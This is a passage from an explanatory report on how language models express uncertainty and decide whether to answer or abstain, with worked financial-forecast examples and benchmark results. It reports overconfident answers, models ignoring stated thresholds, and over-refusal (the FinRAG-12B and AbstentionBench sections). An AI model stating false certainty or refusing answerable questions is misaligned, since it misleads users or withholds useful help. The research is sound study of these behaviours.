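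### Systems that report the evidence separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for probability and evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines *likelihood* as a probability, with each term covering a fixed range. *Confidence* is a judgement in five steps from "very low" to "very high". Report authors base it on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and on how far the sources agree. They should give a likelihood for an event only if their confidence is high or very high.

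Under the guidance, authors who know the sign of a change but not its size should give their confidence in the sign and explain why they do not expect the opposite. If they understand the process poorly and the change could go either way, they should describe the conditions for each direction and assign no confidence level. Under these rules, the 100-year answer could probably include a likelihood, while the ten-analogue answer would probably get only a description such as "limited evidence". Authors also must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so an assistant with no data on a new cryptocurrency token could not call its chances fifty-fifty.

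American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which divides probabilities into seven bands. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. They should also name the causes of uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, identify developments that would change their judgement, and explain any change from an earlier judgement. By the same standard, an assistant that estimated 65% last week and 58% today should tell the person why its estimate changed.

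The two systems attach different words to the same probability:

| Probability | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance |
| 58.6% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 70% | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |

At the Dow's monthly base rate of 58.6%, an intelligence analyst would call a rise "likely", but a climate scientist could at most call it "more likely than not".

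Medicine uses GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, lists five considerations for the rating: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* defines the rating as how certain it is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. A directional claim fits this definition well, with no change or no difference as the threshold.

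The certainty rating determines the wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives examples in which a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it if certainty is low. "Probably" here describes the certainty of the evidence, whereas in ICD 203 it means a probability of 55% to 80%. An assistant that borrowed from both systems would use "probably" with two different meanings.

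According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, while observational evidence starts at low because other differences between the groups may explain the result. A claim that buying shares after an interest-rate cut beats buying at other times would therefore start at low, and would fall further if the range of plausible differences included zero. Starting at low seems too strict for a plain base rate, such as a count of past rises, because it isn't a claim about causes. Its certainty can still be lowered for indirectness, for example if the count comes from another country's market.

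These systems have had problems. According to a paper from National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of ICD 203 did not define confidence levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 version describes what confidence may be based on but still gives no criteria for "high" or "low". *Confident, likely, or both?* describes similar criticism of the IPCC's framework, including that the differences between its scales remain unclear. An assistant can avoid some of these problems by giving the evidence, such as "10 similar years", instead of a label such as "low confidence".

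### What people understand by "likely"

Fixed definitions help only readers who know them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human readings of 115 expressions from earlier research, with an average of 336 ratings each. In one of the studies, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a word differently depending on the stakes. For example, "unlikely" could suggest one probability for rain and another for losing a pension.

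"Possible" is even less reliable. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, note that some people take it to mean almost zero and others about 50%. They compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put 11 expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a model uses the word for a 51% chance, an average reader will take it to mean a considerably lower one.

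People also don't read "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, since the human averages for the two words add up to only 85% instead of 100%. For example, if people read "likely" as 70%, they read "unlikely" as about 15%. "A rise is likely" then suggests a 70% chance of a rise, while "a fall is unlikely" suggests 85%. The models' figures added up to nearly 96%, so a model may treat the two sentences as more interchangeable than its readers do.

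A developer can measure how often a particular model is correct when it uses words like "likely". VOCAL, a method proposed by Duan and colleagues, collects many answers with known outcomes and fits a value to each expression so that the values best predict which answers were correct. It estimates values for rare expressions partly from others with similar meanings. If a model's "likely" answers are correct 60% of the time, the developer knows how to interpret the word. The reader still doesn't, so the assistant should print the number, with a word beside it if that makes the sentence easier to read.

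### How wording and length affect trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from an answer how far to trust it. The study used three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Its 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants did not see.

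When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

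In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about 9 words. For every model, participants' trust closely followed the stated confidence. Trust also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help participants identify correct answers. The AUC was 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

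Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's token probability by keeping only the responses in which a participant had happened to see the matching version. In these responses, participants' trust was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A live system might do somewhat worse, because the analysis used selected responses and cut-offs chosen to give good results, although the results were not very sensitive to the cut-offs.

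*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews controlled studies in which access to sources helped people spot incorrect answers, but it also finds that citations can raise trust even when the source barely supports the claim. An assistant that cites a base rate should therefore say what the source counted.

### Three sources for the confidence figure

A developer who wants the wording to match the model's confidence must first measure it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews many methods and finds that AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so some confident answers will be wrong whichever method the developer chooses.

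The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any system. But the model generates its stated confidence as text, which depends on the answer it has just written. Training can improve these self-reports, but they remain generated text, not measurements of the model's internal state.

Before a model writes each *token* (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the only permitted answers are A for a rise and B for a fall, these token probabilities show how strongly the model favours one over the other. In free text, the probability is also split between wordings such as "rise" and "increase", which makes the model look less certain than it is. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, describe token probabilities as a standard output of most models, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty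 Like Human?* (2025) says that commercial services typically do not provide them.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. It needs no special access and works with free text if the developer groups answers with the same meaning. But it takes more compute than a single query, and the result depends on the temperature setting. It also has sampling error. For a one-letter answer at a temperature of 1, the share of A's estimates the token probability with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points for 10 samples and 5 for 100. A single query that returns the probability avoids that error.

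Longer answers add another kind of randomness, because a word chosen by chance early on can change the conclusion. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza give the example of a model forecasting the market after an interest-rate cut. If the model happens to begin with "While", it may continue with reasons for pessimism and end up predicting a fall. They recommend asking for the answer in a single token and keeping any reasoning separate.

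None of these methods measures how much evidence supports a base rate. A model could be almost certain to answer "up" after reading about 7 rises in 10 years, and equally certain after reading about 70 in 100. The second record is stronger evidence, but that has to be judged from the number of years.

### "Inner confidence" and financial news

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza tested token probabilities on 100,000 Reuters news items about individual companies. GPT-4o had to say whether each item was good (A) or bad (B) for the share price, in one letter. The items appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, after the model's training data ended. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of A and B so that they added up to 1, and defined *inner confidence* as the distance from an even split:

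*C* = |*p*(A) − 0.5|.

Inner confidence is 0.4 if either A or B has a probability of 0.9. It gives the same ranking as *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest when the two answers are equally probable.

They then checked each answer against the direction of the share price between that day's opening and close. The model was right about 51% of the time in the fifth of items with the lowest inner confidence, and 64.7% of the time in the highest fifth. Shares rose for about half of the items, so always answering "good" would have done about as well as the least confident answers. The reported t-statistic of 28 for the difference was calculated as if the items were independent, although items about one company on one day share a single outcome. The difference is so large that it would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

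This was not a pure forecast, because the items came out between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., after part of the price movement had already happened, and some articles may have mentioned it. That may be one reason the result is better than that of Singh and Rezaeimanesh, who found that the confidence of two much smaller models was of little use when they predicted the next session.

The researchers' trading test was forward-looking. They gave GPT-4o news from outside market hours, and it assigned each item a letter and a confidence between 0 and 1. A simulated portfolio bought shares with good news, bet against shares with bad news, and held both positions until the end of the day. Other versions of the portfolio used only the items above or below a confidence cut-off, which the researchers reset each month using the previous three months' results.

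| News items used | Annual return above the risk-free rate | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |

The improvement from inner confidence was statistically significant, while the decline with stated confidence was not. These returns are weak evidence of what an investor could earn, because changing the portfolios daily would make trading costs high and the strategy did best with shares in small companies, which are hard to trade. The returns are better evidence that inner confidence helped to identify unreliable predictions.

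Stated confidence failed partly because it varied so little. The model gave exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases, and the cut-off excluded only about 5% of items, compared with 18% for inner confidence. Stated confidence also depended on which letter the model wrote. The researchers took 500 items on which GPT-4o was nearly undecided and asked about each one 100 times. For the same item, stated confidence averaged 0.034 higher after an A than after a B, about a third of its usual spread. Since A always meant good news, the cause could be a preference for the letter or for optimism, and swapping the letters would distinguish the two.

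The two measures still ranked items similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Inner confidence is also badly calibrated as a probability. When the researchers varied the prompt, its average stayed at about 0.48, which corresponds to a 98% probability for the chosen answer. Yet even the most confident fifth of the original answers were right only 64.7% of the time. An assistant should therefore use inner confidence to place an answer in a group, then state how often answers in that group have been right, which is "about 65%" for the top fifth.

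High inner confidence can also be a sign that the model has memorized the answer. When researchers asked GPT-4o for the returns of major indices on past dates, its inner confidence was above 0.45 for the most accurate answers and about 0.25 for inaccurate ones. Such a sign is helpful for a factual question, but in a forecasting test it may indicate look-ahead bias.

### Whether hedged answers are any use

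Some experiments support the common objection that people ignore hedges or cannot use them. In multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement of its answers but not the accuracy of their own. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions.

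Hedges can have the wrong effect. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertainty in the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they assumed the answer had already been checked. Marking uncertainty for the answer as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

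Evidence also suggests that people use hedges well. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants' trust fell sharply when the models' answers expressed uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. If a model instead withholds every doubtful answer, cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% can mean discarding more than half of its correct answers, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

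The disagreement probably depends on what people can do with the information. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to choose an answer, and mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better one. A saver who learns that a forecast is weak can invest less or keep next month's rent in cash, without having to make a better forecast than the assistant. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested that kind of decision.

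A useful hedge changes when the evidence changes, so a hedge that is the same on every answer is useless. "Markets are unpredictable and may rise or fall" is equally true when the chance of a rise is 51% and when it is 95%. An assistant that adds this sentence to every answer is avoiding difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, which ODNI tells analysts not to do.

### A template for an answer

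The template below states the claim first and gives its probability separately from the evidence. The example question is whether the Dow will be higher a month from now.

| Part of the answer | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Claim | A rise is somewhat more likely than a fall, at about 59% to 41%. |
| Base rate | The Dow's monthly average rose in 58.6% of months from January 1900 to December 2000. |
| Number of cases | About 1,200 months, which gives a 95% range of 56% to 61%. |
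| Data quality | The count ends in 2000 and compares monthly averages, not two particular days. |
| Adjustment | None, because the assistant found no signal with a strong enough record. |
| What would change it | A count of day-to-day changes up to the present, or a signal that has clearly preceded more rises than falls. |

The S&P 500's rate of 62.7% since 1926 lies outside the 95% range, which allows for sampling error but not for the choice of reference class. The answer should therefore mention that rate too.

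Because length raises trust without helping people judge an answer, the person should see a short version, with the table available on request:

> There is about a 59% chance that the Dow will be higher in a month. This estimate comes from about 1,200 months in the twentieth century. A similar count for the S&P 500 gives 63%. I found no current news with a good enough record to change the estimate.

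## Deciding whether to answer, answer in part or decline

An assistant can always report that an index has risen in 59% of past months, but many people want a yes or no. Whether the assistant should say "the index will rise" depends on how likely that answer is to be right and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If we call that fraction *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) and the average score is

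(*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

The assistant should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, which is the confidence threshold, and abstain when it does not.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied how recognition systems should trade errors against rejected cases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the threshold in test questions for language models. They point out that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's load limit.

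At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the chance of a rise is 55.7%, saying "it will rise" scores 0.557 − 0.443 × 3, or −0.77 on average, and saying "it will fall" scores −1.23. At this threshold, an assistant should not name a direction when the chance of a rise is between 25% and 75%.

The table shows the average score for saying "the index will rise" at three thresholds when the rule is applied to the S&P 500's record.

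| Horizon | Past periods with a gain | *t* = 0.5 (error costs 1) | *t* = 0.75 (error costs 3) | *t* = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 62.7% | +0.25 | −0.49 | −2.73 |
| One year | 75% | +0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| Five years | 87% | +0.74 | +0.48 | −0.30 |
| Ten years | 96% | +0.92 | +0.84 | +0.60 |

The threshold rule applies only to flat assertions. The month's outcome cannot prove a forecast of "about 56%" right or wrong, so the Brier score is the appropriate way to judge it. The assistant can be nearly certain that it counted the past cases correctly, so it can report their frequency even when it should not predict the outcome. A developer who applied the threshold to the whole reply would suppress the useful frequency along with the bad prediction.

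### Whether every question has a probability

The rule needs a value for *p*, but some questions have no usable base rate. In the earlier example of a cryptocurrency token launched last week, the assistant could find no complete count of similar launches. People disagree about whether the assistant should give a probability anyway.

Many forecasters and Bayesian statisticians hold that a probability can be given without a count of past cases, because they treat it as a degree of belief. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that people's bets reveal such beliefs. Someone who would pay 40 cents but not 60 for a ticket worth a dollar if a token rises in price already has a rough probability in mind. If the assistant gives no number, the person asking still has to decide whether to buy the token, and either choice implies something about the odds.

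On this view, a forecaster should express ignorance through a wider distribution. One who knows nothing about the token's chance of rising could spread belief evenly from 0% to 100%. The average would be 50%, but learning that just three comparable tokens all rose after launch would raise it to 80%.

Prediction markets show that people can put good probabilities on events that happen only once. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested prices from the exchange Polymarket on 1,136 markets for single basketball games. The prices differed from the observed frequencies by less than 3 percentage points on average. But basketball teams have long records, so this is only weak evidence that people can put good probabilities on a token with no record.

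The opposing view, held by followers of the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, is that a number is misleading when people can neither calculate the odds nor count past cases, because it looks like the result of a measurement. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight called this situation uncertainty and distinguished it from risk, where people can do one or the other. Keynes wrote in 1937 that "we simply do not know" the answers to questions such as the price of copper twenty years ahead.

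Their best argument is that ignorance does not determine a single probability distribution. Suppose a token trades at $1 today, and someone knows only that its price in 30 days will be between $0.25 and $4. Spreading belief evenly over the possible prices gives an 80% chance of a rise, because $3 of the $3.75 range lies above $1. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of the price, which makes halving as likely as doubling, gives 50%. With a threshold of 0.75, the answer "it will rise" is allowed under the first method but not the second, though neither uses any information about the token beyond that range.

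A Bayesian can reply that nobody is this ignorant. If the token had an 80% chance of rising and could quadruple, traders would already have bid up the price, so 80% is not a reasonable belief. This is a good reply for a token with an active market, but it relies on evidence about traders, and some questions come with no comparable evidence.

Knight's followers also reply that people who must act anyway do not always need a probability to make a good decision. Someone who spends only what they can afford to lose has a tolerable plan whether the chance of a rise is 30% or 70%.

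The dispute makes no difference to the monthly forecast for a share index, because both sides would report the base rate and neither would make a flat call at a threshold of 0.75. It can matter when the evidence leaves a wide range of plausible probabilities. For example, a century of data put the chance of a gain over ten years between 83% and 99%. At a threshold of 0.9, a Bayesian assistant would average over that uncertainty, get about 93%, and make the call, with an expected score of about +0.3. An assistant that judged each option by its worst plausible result would use 83%, expect a score of −0.7, and abstain. Levi's view that probabilities may remain indeterminate allows a cautious rule like this.

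Testing could settle part of the disagreement for a particular model. A developer can collect the model's guesses on several hundred questions that have no usable count and check them later. If the guesses are well calibrated, the model's record becomes a reference class for similar questions. Until such a record exists, the safer default is probably to give no number, since a reader can't tell whether 50% reflects ignorance or known odds, as with a fair coin. If the person needs a figure for planning, the assistant can offer a wide range and call it a guess.

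### Partial answers

An assistant that cannot make a call usually still has something useful to offer. It can give:

- **A range without a direction.** "In about four months out of five, the index returns between −5% and +7%. I can't tell you whether next month will be a gain or a loss."
- **A conditional answer.** "If shares return 10% a year on average, the chance of losing money over a decade is about 5%. If they return 6%, it is nearly 19%."
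- **A broader base rate, labelled as such.** "I have no record for this company. Over a decade, 56% of American stocks gained, counting companies of every size and age."
- **A request for the missing fact.** "How long do you plan to hold the shares?"

The range is possible because the size of a short-term price move is easier to forecast than its direction. Calm and turbulent periods tend to last, so recent price movements are a fair guide to the size of the next ones, but a much poorer guide to their direction.

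The earlier formula shows how different the two tasks are. An average return of 8% a year is about 0.67% a month. The table gives the chances for a calm month and a turbulent one, assuming a normal distribution.

| | Calm month | Turbulent month |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the return | 3% | 7% |
| Chance of a move of more than 5% either way | 10% | 48% |
| Chance of a rise | 59% | 54% |

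Knowing which kind of month it is changes the chance of a large move almost fivefold, but it changes the chance of a rise by only 5 percentage points. In a calm month, the claim "the index will move by no more than 5%" has a 90% chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.75, that claim scores +0.6 on average, so the assistant can state the size of the move without hedging even when it has to decline to predict the direction.

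Competition between traders helps explain the difference. If they could tell that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise today instead. A forecast of a large move in an unknown direction gives them no reason to buy or sell the share itself, so their trading doesn't remove the pattern. They can bet on the size of a move with options, but this mainly changes the price of the options.

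A model should ask for more information only if the reply could change its answer. The holding period is worth asking about, for example, because the chance of a gain on an index rises from 63% over a month to 96% over ten years. *FinRiskAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk reviews, tests whether a model correctly decides to go ahead or ask for more evidence, and whether the evidence it asks for would resolve something that the review still needs.

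Sometimes the assistant can give a conditional answer and ask for the missing fact in the same reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The assistant can explain that the prescribed dose is 5 mg times the weight in kilograms and ask what the dog weighs.

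A model needs to decide separately whether to answer each part of a multi-part question. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) describes a system that splits a financial question into separate claims and checks each against the evidence. The final answer includes the claims that pass, with citations, and a sentence about insufficient evidence for each one that fails. The system counts the answer as an abstention only if every claim fails. The main danger is that the reader overlooks the missing part. If someone asks whether a company's revenue grew and whether it will keep growing, they can easily mistake a well-cited answer about last year for an answer to both questions.

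When the assistant can't support any part of an answer, it should still explain why. The tax system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) gives its reason for abstaining in plain language, and can point to the closest documents it found and explain what they lack. This helps an analyst decide whether to keep looking. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) adds that users should not take an abstention as proof that no answer exists. An assistant that finds no count of token launches should therefore say so, without claiming that nobody can know the number, which is usually inaccurate.

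### Whether models recognise questions they cannot answer

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of this ability. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
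- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary fact.
- The person's intention is unclear.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models were fairly good at abstaining on questions whose answers nobody knows, but struggled with the other kinds of question. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. They often mentioned the uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

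The benchmark counts any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question. Its scores therefore do not distinguish declining to answer from giving a helpful partial answer. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability on finance in *RealFin*. They removed a fact needed to determine the answer, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, from exam-style questions in English and Chinese. One original question stated that a bond's yield would fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The altered version left out this figure and asked for the size of the fall. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 from the four options, with a confidence of 85. Its explanation was that 10 or 20 would be too little and 30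 more than enough.

Removing facts from the English questions raised the measured accuracy of the general-purpose models, from 80.6% to 89.0% for GPT-5.1-mini. This is hard to interpret, because an answer should not count as correct if the remaining facts don't justify it. In at least one published example, the scoring still used the original answer, so a model could apparently get credit for guessing the missing fact.

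In a further, more informative test, Dai and colleagues replaced the original answer with "none of the above", making that the correct choice every time. A model could score 100% by always choosing it, so they also checked whether the model's explanation named the missing fact. The table shows the English results for three models.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Named the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
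| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% |

Most of these correct choices would not lead to a useful partial answer, because a model that cannot identify the missing fact cannot produce a request for it. Fin-R1-7B, a small model trained for financial reasoning, did best on this measure. In its explanations, it checked for missing inputs before choosing.

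Older models often failed to abstain at all. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* found that the models tested on the medical benchmark rarely chose "I abstain" even when the researchers hid the question. Recent models vary far more. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question had four possible answers and an "I abstain" option. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a false one. Each model answered both versions three times.

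The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and is approximate.

| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with it removed | Accuracy when answering, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
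| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. Astra chose the right answer on about 34% of the questions when it was available. If it had abstained on all of those questions once the right answer was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points, but it rose by 11. On most of them, it apparently chose a false option instead.

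Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false if the right answer is among the choices. Under the threshold rule, though, a model that does not know the answer should abstain even if the answer is listed. With the right answer present and a penalty of 3 for errors, Astra would score about +0.25 per question, Fable −0.14 and Sol −0.69. Of the eight models, only Astra would beat one that always abstained. With no penalty, Sol would score 58%, well above Astra's 34%. No experts checked the questions, so some of the answers marked right may be wrong.

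### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An assistant could judge its chance of being right accurately but still fail to act on that judgment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that models' confidence predicts when they abstain. To test whether the link is causal, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to strengthen or weaken a signal associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they strengthened the signal and more when they weakened it.

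A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer without applying the threshold it was given. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that study when its instructions set the threshold at 10%. The questions had four options, and a blind guess would be right about 25% of the time, so the model should have answered all of them.

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and stated the confidence threshold for answering in each one. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. When each wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

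Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models adjusted even less. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models still answered almost every question. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The results may differ partly because Kalai and colleagues' prompts stated the threshold itself, while these prompts stated the penalty.

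Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models by discarding answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but their scores stayed below zero because their stated confidence was too high.

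Moon's experiments show that a high abstention rate can be misleading, because it can result from the prompt's wording rather than the threshold. The experiments used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than 1 percentage point.

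Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. Moon asked the model in a second query whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the result into a calibrated probability. The system then answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The method worked when the correction was fitted on the same kinds of questions as the test. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on a harder set, the system scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than one that always abstained. A developer who wants to set a threshold for market questions therefore needs a record of the model's answers to market questions.

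### Scoring answers and abstentions together

Researchers often judge a model's accuracy and answer rate together by plotting *risk*, the error rate among the questions answered, against *coverage*, the answer rate. They rank the answers by confidence and calculate the error rate for the most confident answer, the top two, and so on down the list. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and a lower value is better.

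Suppose a model answers four questions and its third most confident answer is wrong. The error rates among its one, two, three and four most confident answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average to an AURC of 0.15. If the least confident answer had been the wrong one instead, the AURC would be 0.06. Like the AUC, the AURC uses only the order of the confidence figures, so it does not show whether a model is far too confident in everything.

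Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure that depends on the level of confidence as well as the order. The Behavioral Alignment Score assumes that a user answers whenever the model's stated confidence *s* is at least the threshold *t*, and averages the resulting score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 point at every threshold up to *s* and 0 above it, so it scores *s* in total. For a wrong answer, adding up the penalties of *t*/(1 − *t*) over the same thresholds gives

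*s* + ln(1 − *s*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is −0.26 for a wrong answer at 55.7% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

If a model states confidence *s* and its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* equals *p*. An answer with a 55.7% chance of being right scores 0.20 on average if the model states 55.7%, 0.09 if it states 80%, and −1.05 if it states 99%. Understating confidence also lowers the expected score. A model that is right 90% of the time averages 0.67 if it states 90% and 0.43 if it states 50%.

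Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them older than those in the Arctic study. All twelve scored below zero on short factual questions. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06, which means it stated near certainty in many of its wrong answers. GPT-oss was right 75.0% of the time and scored 0.57.

The score has two limitations for an assistant. A few wrong answers at almost 100% confidence can outweigh hundreds of good ones, since the penalty has no limit. The score also measures what a user could gain by applying a threshold to the stated confidence, not what the model does when it decides for itself whether to answer. Since models often ignore thresholds, developers need to score those decisions separately.

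Abstaining too often also withholds useful answers, and this loss is easy to miss because the person never sees them. With a threshold of 0.75, an assistant that abstains on 100 questions it had a 90% chance of getting right gives up an average of 60 points. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* recommends reporting both how often a system abstains when the evidence is sufficient and how often it answers without support.

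When a company's system doesn't answer a question, someone has to deal with it. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a tool that checks the answers of financial AI agents. On one benchmark, the tool accepted fewer wrong answers than a language model acting as judge, but it also rejected more correct ones and abstained more often, which left more work for human reviewers.

*FinRAG-12B*, a paper on a question-answering model for banks, treats both declining too rarely and declining too often as failures. The original model said "I don't know" to 4.3% of questions, GPT-4.1 to 20.2% and the bank model to 12%. The paper calls the original model's rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's over-refusal. These rates alone do not show which model decided best, because that depends on how many of the questions had an answer in the bank's documents and which ones each model declined.

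## Prompting and training models to report uncertainty and abstain

Many models in the previous section's tests answered questions on which abstaining would have scored better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this guessing to two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further to be accurate and helpful. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

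### Why models guess

The preprint opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, which was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. The explanation from pretraining has four steps:

1. A pretrained model reproduces the patterns of its training text. If "was born on" is usually followed by a date, the model usually writes a date there.
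2. Spelling follows patterns, and the text repeats the capital of France many times. An obscure person's birthday has neither advantage, so a model that has not seen it cannot work it out.
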